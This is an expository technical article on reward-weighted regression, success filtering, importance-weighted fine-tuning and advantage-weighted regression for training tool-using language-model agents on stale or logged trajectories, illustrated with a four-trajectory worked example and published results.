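# Reward-weighted and off-policy objectives for training language-model agents

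## Agents, trajectories and old data

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a numerical reward, and an update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now apply this to agents, which are language models that use tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The textbook method needs fresh attempts from the current model, but agents produce these slowly, so developers also train on attempts by an earlier version of the model or by another model. A simple way to do this is to raise the log-probability of each recorded attempt in proportion to a weight. The weight may be the reward, the reward minus a reference value (the baseline), or an exponential of either. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update when the data is fresh, but it does when the data is old, and this causes much of the difficulty.

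### From language model to policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. That makes it a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. When a model only writes text, each new token is added to the end of the existing text, so the action fully determines the next situation and the only randomness is in the model's choice of token.

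Tools change this because they return text that the model did not generate. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine, using a typical loop. The model reasons in writing, then puts a query between two special tags. The training software pauses generation, runs the search and adds the retrieved passages to the text. The model then continues until it gives a final answer or reaches its limit on actions. In one recorded run, the model has to find where the singer behind the fragrance "Curious" was born. It searches for the fragrance, reads that Britney Spears launched it, searches for her birthplace, runs a third search that adds nothing new, and answers McComb, Mississippi.

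The whole record is a trajectory. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write it as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T).$$

The task is $x$, everything the model writes in turn $t$ (reasoning and tool calls together) is $a_t$, and the environment's reply, or observation, is $o_t$. One turn may contain hundreds of tokens.

### Why the loss covers only the model's own tokens

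Write $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $P$ for the environment's own behaviour. The probability of a trajectory is then a product of two kinds of factor:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; \prod_t P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient, the direction in parameter space that training follows:

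$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Code that sums log-probabilities over the full sequence also trains the model to write its own search results, because the model assigns probabilities to that text too. The usual remedy is a mask. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes running the model once over the full sequence and keeping the log-probabilities only at positions the model wrote. The model still conditions on the observations. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, the model must read the returned rows to write its next query, but it receives no gradient for predicting them.

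The mask's effect varies considerably between studies. In Jin and colleagues' tests on seven question-answering benchmarks, training without the mask lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.431 to 0.343 and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.303 to 0.262. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real search engine with a simulated one, found a smaller drop, from 36.07 to 34.53 on a 100-point scale. In *Tool-Star* (2025), where the agent has several tools, training without the mask quickly collapsed to a reward of −1. This contrasts with earlier single-tool experiments, and *Tool-Star* speculates that feedback from many tools is more destabilising.

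Unmasking observations may help before reinforcement learning, when developers often fine-tune a model to imitate recorded trajectories without a reward. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal sessions and trained them to predict the observations too, which made up about 45% of the tokens. After the same reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at the first attempt, against 5.6% for the masked version. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its masked version at the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when allowed sixteen attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). It is unclear whether such gains come from learning how the environment works. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) swapped the true observations for mismatched ones and found that training widened the range of tasks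 solved even when the reward carried no information about the environment. In any case, predicting observations is a separate objective added to the first, so the derivation above still holds, and a reward should not multiply the log-probability of text that the policy did not produce.

### Four trajectories

A real task has more possible trajectories than anyone could list. A task with only four allows every calculation by hand. Suppose an agent must look up the date of a customer's last order. It can succeed or fail, and its tool calls can be well-formed or malformed. (It can succeed with malformed calls if, say, the database returns an error but the date appears elsewhere in the conversation.)

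| Trajectory | Task | Tool calls | Probability under μ | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | well-formed | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | succeeds | malformed | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | fails | well-formed | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | fails | malformed | 0.2 | 0 |

The behaviour policy μ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the training data. The reward $R(\tau)$ here depends only on the outcome, as in *Search-R1*, where the answer must match a reference string. Many developers use a composite reward that also gives points for format, tool use or brevity. The expected reward of a policy is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$, which is 0.2 for μ. In these data, well-formed attempts succeed less often (one in seven) than malformed ones (one in three).

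Training on another policy's data calls for some measure of how far apart the two policies are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The environment's factors cancel in the fraction, so the calculation needs only the probabilities of the model's own tokens. Order matters. Take a policy π that always succeeds, half the time by A and half by B. Then KL(π‖μ) is log 5, about 1.61. But KL(μ‖π) is infinite, because μ often produces C and π never does. Developers use KL divergence mainly to penalise a model for drifting from a reference policy. It can also screen data: Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, drop any trajectory on which an approximate KL divergence between the old and current policies, averaged over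 its tokens, exceeds a threshold.

### Where the old data come from

Training is on-policy when the current policy produced the data (μ = π) and off-policy when some other policy did. Agent training is usually off-policy, mostly because generating trajectories is slow. *PEARL* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured a run on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks. Generation took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many processors as training. More hardware would not have closed the gap, because each turn must wait for the one before it. *PEARL* estimates that generation would still take 216 seconds with unlimited processors, compared with 164 seconds for the training step.

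Trajectories also differ greatly in length. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest attempts in a batch took more than four times as long as the median. A synchronous system waits for the complete batch before updating the model, which leaves most of its processors idle while the slowest attempts finish. The report on Zhipu's open model, *GLM-5* (2026), gives this as the reason for moving to asynchronous training, in which some machines generate trajectories continuously while others update the model on those already received. The drawback is staleness, the number of updates between the policy that generated a trajectory and the policy now learning from it. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that the generating machines may load new parameters several times during one long attempt, so several versions of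 the policy may produce a single trajectory.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, therefore define a trajectory's staleness as the average staleness of its tokens. Suppose version 10 of a model writes half of a trajectory's tokens, version 12 writes the rest, and the trainer picks the trajectory up at version 15. The two halves are 5 and 3 updates old, so the trajectory's staleness is 4. Of this, 1 built up while the trajectory was being written and 3 while it sat finished in a queue. In principle, discarding surplus trajectories can avoid the staleness that builds up in the queue.

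Researchers do not yet know how much staleness a training run can tolerate, and practice varies. In mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues, allowing a greater lag slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes discarding any trajectory more than one update old. Yet Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool for 1,450 updates, at a lag of about eight, without collapse. The number of updates is a crude measure of staleness, because one large update can change a policy more than several small ones.

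Asynchrony is only one source of off-policy data. Some methods make several updates on one batch, which is off-policy from the second update onwards. Replay goes further by storing trajectories for reuse. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) note that the standard practice of discarding each trajectory after one update is wasteful, but that stored trajectories quickly become outdated because language-model policies change fast. Their buffer evicts old trajectories and mixes the rest with fresh data.

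Logs from a different model are the most off-policy case. Zhang and colleagues trained two much smaller Qwen3 models on the 50,000 terminal sessions from DeepSeek-V3.2. In *SAPD*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the economic reason for using logs: executable environments are costly to build, maintain and run, whereas recorded trajectories already exist. Their method is a hybrid in which the model writes new responses to recorded histories.

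Even a system with no lag may be slightly off-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities for the same token from the same parameters. Hu and colleagues therefore store each token's probability when it is generated instead of recomputing it later. Logs from another model may lack these probabilities, in which case objectives that need them can't be used.

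### REINFORCE and the baseline

The basic on-policy method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It needs the gradient of the expected reward, and gets it from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Writing $\pi(\tau)$ for the full trajectory probability,

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla\pi(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big].$$

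So one can sample trajectories, multiply each one's log-probability gradient by its reward, and average. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise, and the difference $R(\tau)-b$ is the advantage. The proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, which Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce from Williams, takes two lines:

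$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big] = b\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)} = b\sum_\tau\nabla\pi(\tau)$$

$$= b\,\nabla\sum_\tau\pi(\tau) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each of the four trajectories, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and still equals μ. The expected gradient is then +0.08 for the scores of A and B, −0.12 for C and −0.04 for D. The baseline doesn't change these values, but it does change the variance. Summed over the four scores, the variance of a single-sample estimate is 0.215 with no baseline, 0.141 with the average reward (0.2) as the baseline, and 0.113 with the best constant baseline (0.42). The average reward is therefore a good baseline here but not the best one. Weaver and Tao show that it becomes optimal for long-running tasks in the limit where distant rewards count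 as much as near ones.

Developers do not know a task's average reward in advance, so they estimate it, most commonly with the mean reward of a group of $K$ trajectories sampled for that task. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for training language models, subtracts this mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) states in *ARCA* that the proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action. A group mean does depend on it, because it includes the trajectory's own reward. This makes the advantage $(1-1/K)$ times what it would be with the mean of the other trajectories, so the expected gradient shrinks slightly but keeps its direction. Leaving each trajectory out of its own baseline avoids this shrinkage.

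Groups have other drawbacks. With a success rate of 0.2, about 17% of groups of eight contain no success, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. In an asynchronous system, trajectories that finish early also become stale before the slowest in their group is done, so Hou and colleagues sample one trajectory per task and train a second model to predict the baseline. Hu and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole batch, across different tasks. In a controlled comparison on mathematics problems, using the batch mean scored within 0.5 points of using a group mean.

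The proof depends on its first line, where the $\pi(\tau)$ from sampling cancels the $\pi(\tau)$ in the denominator. If the trajectories come from μ, these factors don't cancel, and the sum $b\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\nabla\pi(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$ is generally not zero. The reward term has the same problem. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) observes that the REINFORCE formula no longer gives the gradient of the expected reward when μ replaces π. On old data, the choice of baseline therefore affects the direction of training as well as its noise.

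## Reward-weighted regression: imitating trajectories in proportion to their reward

One way around the problem of old data is to stop treating it as a sample from the current policy and to imitate it selectively. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every recorded trajectory equally. Reward-weighted regression gives each trajectory a non-negative weight, so the model copies the better ones more:

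$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[w(\tau)\,\log\pi(\tau)\big].$$

The weight $w(\tau)$ is the reward itself or an increasing function of it, usually an exponential. The formula needs samples from μ but not their probabilities under μ, so it also works on trajectories logged from another model.

### A lower bound on expected reward

The idea predates language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Dayan and Hinton analysed a learning procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 and gave conditions under which it always raises the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Their proof uses expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that improves a quantity by repeatedly maximising a simpler lower bound on it. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), Peters and Schaal generalised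 the approach to robot control and named it reward-weighted regression.

Applied to trajectories, the derivation is short. Suppose no reward is negative, and let $q$ be any probability distribution over the trajectories that earn something. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log J(\pi) = \log\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)} \;\ge\; \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

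The algorithm alternates two steps. The E-step sets $q(\tau)=\mu(\tau)R(\tau)/J(\mu)$, which makes the two sides equal at the current policy μ because the fraction then equals $J(\mu)$ for every trajectory. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and maximises the right-hand side over π. Only $\log\pi(\tau)$ depends on π, so this is equivalent to maximising $\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)$, which is the weighted objective above with $w=R$. The bound equalled $\log J(\mu)$ before the M-step and the M-step cannot lower it, so the new policy's expected reward is at least that of μ, however large the step.

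### The target policy

For any non-negative weights, define

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\mu(\tau)\,w(\tau)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,w(\tau).$$

The weighted objective then equals $-Z\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a term that does not depend on π. It is largest at $\pi=\pi^*$, where the divergence is zero. The target policy is therefore the behaviour policy times the weight, normalised to sum to one.

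In the four-trajectory example, using the outcome reward as the weight removes C and D and leaves A and B at 0.5 each. The target always succeeds, but it makes malformed tool calls half the time, up from 30% under μ. The rate rises because trajectories with equal rewards keep their relative proportions from μ, and successful trajectories under μ had malformed calls more often than failed ones. Training on this reward therefore changes how often tool calls are well-formed, even though the reward has no term for them.

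When training starts from π = μ, reward-weighted regression has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE at the first step. After that, the two methods differ because REINFORCE draws new trajectories from the updated policy, while reward-weighted regression keeps using the trajectory frequencies in μ.

A random environment complicates this slightly. No policy can match π* exactly if doing so would require the database or search engine to respond differently. The best an unrestricted policy can do is multiply the probability of each action by the average weight of the trajectories in which that action followed that history:

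$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)=\mu(a\mid h)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\mid h,a]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\mid h]}.$$

### The same form from a limit on drift

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, reached a similar result from a different starting point. Their concern was that choosing a policy purely for its measured reward ignores how little data may support it. They therefore maximised expected reward while requiring the new policy to stay within a fixed KL divergence ε of the data. Their version deals with states and actions in a continuing task. For complete trajectories, the problem is to maximise

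$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)R(\tau)-\beta\Big(\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}-\varepsilon\Big)-\lambda\Big(\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)-1\Big),$$

where β is the price of moving away from μ, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(\tau)$ to zero gives $R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}-\beta-\lambda=0$, and therefore

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big).$$

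This is again μ times a weight, but the weight is now exponential. The limit ε determines the temperature β. In the example, a limit of 0.11 corresponds to β = 1 and a success rate of 0.40, and a limit of 1.45 corresponds to β = 0.2 and a success rate of 0.97. Any limit of at least log 5 (about 1.61) permits the policy that always succeeds.

A neural network can only approximate π*. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) choose the network that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which gives the weighted log-likelihood again. (They first subtract a predicted value from the reward, as the next section explains.) This divergence takes the two policies in the opposite order from the limit. It becomes very large when the network gives little probability to something π* does often, so a network too small to copy all the good behaviour in the data will tend to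 spread its probability over all of it instead of mastering one part.

Because μ multiplies everything, the result depends heavily on the quality of the data. Peters and colleagues tested their method on a simulated table-tennis robot that chose among strokes and earned 1 for a successful hit and 0 otherwise. Starting from a success rate of about 24%, the method could settle too early at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%.

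### Linear and exponential weights compared

Seemingly harmless changes to the reward affect the two kinds of weight differently. Each row of the table shows the target policy for one choice of weight in the example.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (μ itself) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $R$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $R+1$ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
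| $\exp(R)$, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| $\exp(5R)$, β = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Adding 1 to every reward does not change which trajectories are better or by how much, but it cuts the linear target's success rate from 1 to 0.33. A developer who gives every completed attempt one point makes exactly this change. The reason is visible in the target's expected reward, which for linear weights in a task like this one is

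$$J(\pi^*)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]}=J(\mu)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(R)}{J(\mu)}.$$

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the variance but raises the average in the denominator, so the improvement shrinks. In the example, it falls from 0.8 to 0.13. The first gradient step is the same for $R$ and $R+1$, as follows from the baseline proof when π = μ, but continued training on the same data produces different policies.

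Subtracting a constant can be worse. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward gives C and D negative weights and makes $Z$ equal to −0.3, so there is no target policy. The objective also has no maximum, because C's term grows without limit as the probability of C approaches zero. Linear weights therefore need non-negative rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the target policy, since the constant cancels in the normalisation and only changes the size of the gradient.

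Exponential weights have the opposite sensitivities. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies every trajectory's weight by $\exp(c/\beta)$, which cancels, and negative rewards cause no problems. But multiplying the rewards by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5, so moving from a 0–1 scale to a 0–5 scale while leaving β at 1 changes the target success rate from 0.40 to 0.97. Sharp weights also tend to concentrate on a few trajectories, which reduces the effective sample size.

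Exponential weights can also favour the wrong action when outcomes are random. Peters and Schaal required an increasing transformation of the reward and held that it would leave the best policy unchanged. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021) gives a counterexample. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so their average rewards are 1 and 2/3. Under the weight $3^R$, the averages become 3 and 11/3, so the worse action has the larger weight. This cannot happen when the reward is always 0 or 1, because the average weight then rises with the probability of success, but it can happen when a composite reward takes more than two values.

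### When repetition reaches the optimum

Each round of reward-weighted regression improves on the policy that produced the data, but that does not mean repeated rounds reach the best possible policy. Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, they do. Let $Q_n(s,a)$ be the expected future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi_n$, and let $V_n(s)$ be its average over the actions of $\pi_n$. The update is

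$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q_n(s,a)}{V_n(s)},$$

which is the earlier formula for a random environment with the reward as the weight. Expected reward never falls in any situation, and rises wherever the available actions differ in value. The policies converge to an optimal one, and with finitely many situations and actions the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically. The proof assumes the following:

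- Every reward is strictly positive. One can shift a bounded reward to meet this condition.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability in every situation.
- The policy can represent any distribution, and the values $Q_n$ and $V_n$ are exact.
- The weights are linear in the reward.
- Each round uses data from the latest policy.

No language-model agent meets all of these conditions. Its network can represent only some policies, and its values are estimated from finite samples. An agent that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure also breaks the first condition, and Štrupl and colleagues discuss zero rewards in an appendix without treating them fully. If an action's few recorded uses all ended in failure, its weight is zero and it disappears from the target even if it was a good choice. The experiment in the same paper meets the theory's conditions. It uses a small grid of four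 rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other move, and calculates the values exactly. The policy's error fell smoothly towards zero.

The condition about fresh data matters most for training on logs. With the weight $R+1$ in the example, the first round doubles the odds of success, which raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.33. If each new policy generates the next batch, the odds double again every round, and the success rate rises to 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and, after seven rounds in total, 0.97. If training continues on the original batch instead, the target stays at 0.33 regardless of the number of passes. Adding a larger constant to the reward slows the improvement, so with 9 instead of 1, reaching 0.97 takes 46 rounds.

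Sharper weights can partly replace repeated sampling. Five rounds at β = 1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.2, at least when each trajectory's reward is fixed. But this works only for trajectories in the data. A batch of ten from μ has a 35% chance of not containing A, and reweighting can't add it. Later rounds also test the new policy in situations the old one rarely reached.

Training on a mix of old and new data falls between the two cases. Peng and colleagues treat a store of past trajectories as samples from a mixture of all the policies that contributed to it. Their objective measures improvement over the average of those policies, so a new policy can improve on that average and still be worse than its immediate predecessor. Štrupl and colleagues left convergence with past data to future work and noted that it would need a correction such as importance sampling.

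### Filtering as a reward of zero or one

When the reward is 0 or 1, linear weighting amounts to sampling attempts, fine-tuning on the successes, and repeating. The target distribution is μ conditioned on success. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes fine-tuning on successes as a reward-weighted objective in which every positive reward is 1.

Several well-known methods for language models follow this recipe. STaR (2022) fine-tunes a model on its own written reasoning that led to correct answers. RAFT (2023) keeps the samples that a reward model ranks highest, so whether it keeps a sample depends on the others in the batch. ReST-EM, published soon afterwards, presents sampling and filtering as the E-step and fine-tuning as the M-step. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that methods of this kind tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text generation, particularly reasoning.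 It also points out that the loss does not limit drift from the original model. Developers limit it only by stopping after a certain number of rounds.

When filtering covers many tasks, a task with a success rate of 0.8 contributes eight times as many successes as one with a rate of 0.1, and a task the model never solves contributes none. This would not matter if the policy could represent any distribution, because each task would have its own target. But a real network shares its parameters across tasks, and Štrupl and colleagues note that approximation errors then count for more in situations that are common and have high value. So unless developers balance the data, filtering trains the model mostly on tasks it could already do.

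### Tightening the bound with importance weights

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, look at filtering through a slightly different bound. The expected reward of π can be written as an average over old data, with each trajectory multiplied by a probability ratio:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big].$$

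Since $x\ge 1+\log x$, the expected reward is at least $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)]$ plus a constant. With a 0/1 reward, maximising this bound is the same as fine-tuning on the successes. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on the same link between reward-weighted regression and fine-tuning for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is exact at π = μ and loosens as π moves away from μ. In the example, the bound is 0.52 for the policy that always succeeds by A or B, although that policy's true expected reward is 1.

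The remedy is to apply the inequality around a more recent policy. If $q$ is a copy of the model from slightly earlier in training, then

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{q(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\,\log\pi(\tau)\Big]+\text{constant},$$

with equality at $\pi=q$. Refreshing $q$ as training proceeds keeps the bound close. If $q$ always equals the current policy, the gradient is exactly that of the expected reward, and the ratio stands in for fresh sampling. But the method now needs the probabilities under μ, or a reference model in place of μ, and the ratios can become extreme. The implementation in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) follows the original settings and clips them to between 0.2 and 1.8.

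The ratio adds nothing in the example, since plain filtering already has a target that always succeeds. It can help only when the model cannot reproduce every success. The ratio gives more weight to successes that the model has come to favour, which lets the model concentrate on those instead of covering all of them.

The evidence comes from mathematics and science questions rather than agent tasks. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, beating ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The AIME figure corresponds to 20 of 30 problems, so a few answers either way would change it noticeably. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found a smaller gain when training on filtered samples. The average over five mathematics benchmarks was 31.86 with importance weights and 30.28 without them. In a separate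 comparison on ordinary fine-tuning data, the weighted version sometimes did worse than the plain one. That paper proposes a competing method, so there was less reason to tune this one carefully, but the two results together suggest a modest benefit that depends on the set-up.

### Results on agents

The clearest measurements for agents come from Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a 72-billion-parameter model that solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software-repair tasks, and often wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts (about 9%) whose code passed the tests. One pass of fine-tuning on these attempts raised the score to 20.5%.

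A successful run may contain commands that produced a formatting error, and imitating the full run would teach those too. So they also changed the filter, keeping such turns in the history but giving them no gradient. In the four-trajectory example, the model would learn from the rest of trajectory B's successful run without imitating its malformed call.

Reinforcement learning with fresh trajectories then raised the same model's score to 35.7% and, with a longer context, to 39.0%. Filtering accounts for 9.1 of the 27.6 points gained. These figures don't compare the objectives fairly, because filtering ran for a single round and reinforcement learning for more than 100 iterations. Filtering served here in its most common role for agents, as a first stage that takes little compute and gets the model to use its tools properly.

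*CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, repeats the filtering. Each round adds newly verified trajectories to all the earlier ones and fine-tunes the original model on the combined set, to avoid drift. This departs from the assumptions of the convergence theorem, because the data in later rounds come from a mixture of policies and not only the latest. *CUA-Master* also finishes with reinforcement learning, to get past a plateau in capability.

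In other projects the successes come from a stronger model. For *Marathoner* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks through three different agent programs. The developers kept 40,820 successful trajectories, about a quarter of the total if each program made one attempt per task, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on them for five passes. Here μ is the teacher, so the target is the teacher's behaviour when it succeeds. A much smaller model may not be able to represent that behaviour, and the objective does not favour successes that the smaller model could reproduce.

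Training on filtered trajectories teaches a model whatever behavior they share, whether or not the reward measures it. *CacheRL* (2026) reports this effect in an agent that calls tools over several turns. GPT-5 graded 1,527 trajectories, and the developers kept the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5 for answer quality. Adding these to 3,689 existing examples raised the validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607. Training on the 673 alone, however, cut the share of cases in which the agent called a tool from 83% to 52%. The selected trajectories averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original data, partly because an earlier step had limited them to five. The same mechanism appeared in the four-trajectory example, where well-formed calls fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

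### What goes missing with the failures

Filtering discards most of what an agent produces on hard tasks, including about 91% of the attempts in Golubev and colleagues' first stage. This loses information about the task. If A and B are equally common, the filtered data look the same whether μ succeeded 20% or 90% of the time. They also don't show that C was the usual way to fail. Training on A and B lowers the probability of C only because probabilities must sum to one, and the objective treats C the same as a trajectory that was never tried.

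Failed runs also help to separate useful actions from merely harmless ones. In *Search-R1*, the search agent that found Britney Spears's birthplace made a third search that added nothing. Because the run succeeded, filtering would reinforce that search as strongly as the two that mattered. Comparing the run with failed ones that included the same kind of search could show that the search contributed little.

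Golubev and colleagues describe a case where dropping failures may do harm. During reinforcement learning, developers often exclude runs that exceed the model's context limit, to reduce noise in the reward. In their setting, the agent was often repeating itself in these runs. Excluding the runs removes the penalty for looping, and Golubev and colleagues warn that loops can then become more frequent.

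Imitating whole failed runs teaches the model their mistakes, so *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) filters individual steps instead. A second language model judges which steps of an unsuccessful run are worth copying, and the agent trains only on those. This recovers some of the discarded data, but it relies on the judge and still doesn't use bad steps as examples of what to avoid. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, an objective without negative examples has a maximum and is easy to optimise, but it keeps the policy close to μ, which limits how far training can go before the model must generate new data.

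## Advantage-weighted regression: subtracting the expected reward first

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) weights each attempt by how its reward compares with the average reward the behaviour policy, which produced the data, gets from the same situation. A success on a task the policy nearly always fails therefore gets more weight than a success on one it nearly always solves, whereas reward-weighted regression weights the two equally. Peng and colleagues introduced AWR in 2019 for simulated robots, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Like reward-weighted regression, it doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

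### The algorithm

Let $s$ be a situation (for a language model, the text so far), $a$ an action, and $R$ the return, meaning the total reward from that point to the end of the attempt. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its attempts to a buffer of recent data.
2. Fit a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from each situation, by ordinary regression on the whole buffer.
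3. Give each recorded action the weight $\exp\big((R-V(s))/\beta\big)$, and cut any weight above a fixed limit down to that limit.
4. Fit the next policy by maximising the weighted log-likelihood of the recorded actions.

In the original experiments, each round added about 2,000 recorded actions to a buffer of 50,000, so an action stayed in use for about 25 rounds. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 and limited the weights to 20, because occasional huge weights made the gradients explode. With these settings, any action that beats the prediction by more than 0.15 gets the maximum weight. Training on fixed logs skips the first step and uses the logs as the buffer.

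### Derivation from expected improvement

The derivation asks how much a new policy π would improve on μ. Let $V(s)$ now be the true average return of μ from $s$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the average return from taking $a$ and then following μ, minus $V(s)$. Along any trajectory, the values of the intermediate situations cancel:

$$\sum_t\big[r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=R(\tau)-V(s_0).$$

Averaged over trajectories from π, the left side is the expected sum of advantages and the right side is the improvement, so

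$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Old data cannot show which situations π would reach. Peng and colleagues therefore use the situations that μ reached, with frequencies $d_\mu(s)$. This is a good approximation only while the two policies are close, so they also limit the average KL divergence between them. Maximising under that limit works as in the previous section, but separately for each situation:

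$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Fitting a network to this target by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ in each situation gives

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_s d_\mu(s)\,\frac{1}{Z(s)}\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

AWR uses this objective without the factor $1/Z(s)$.

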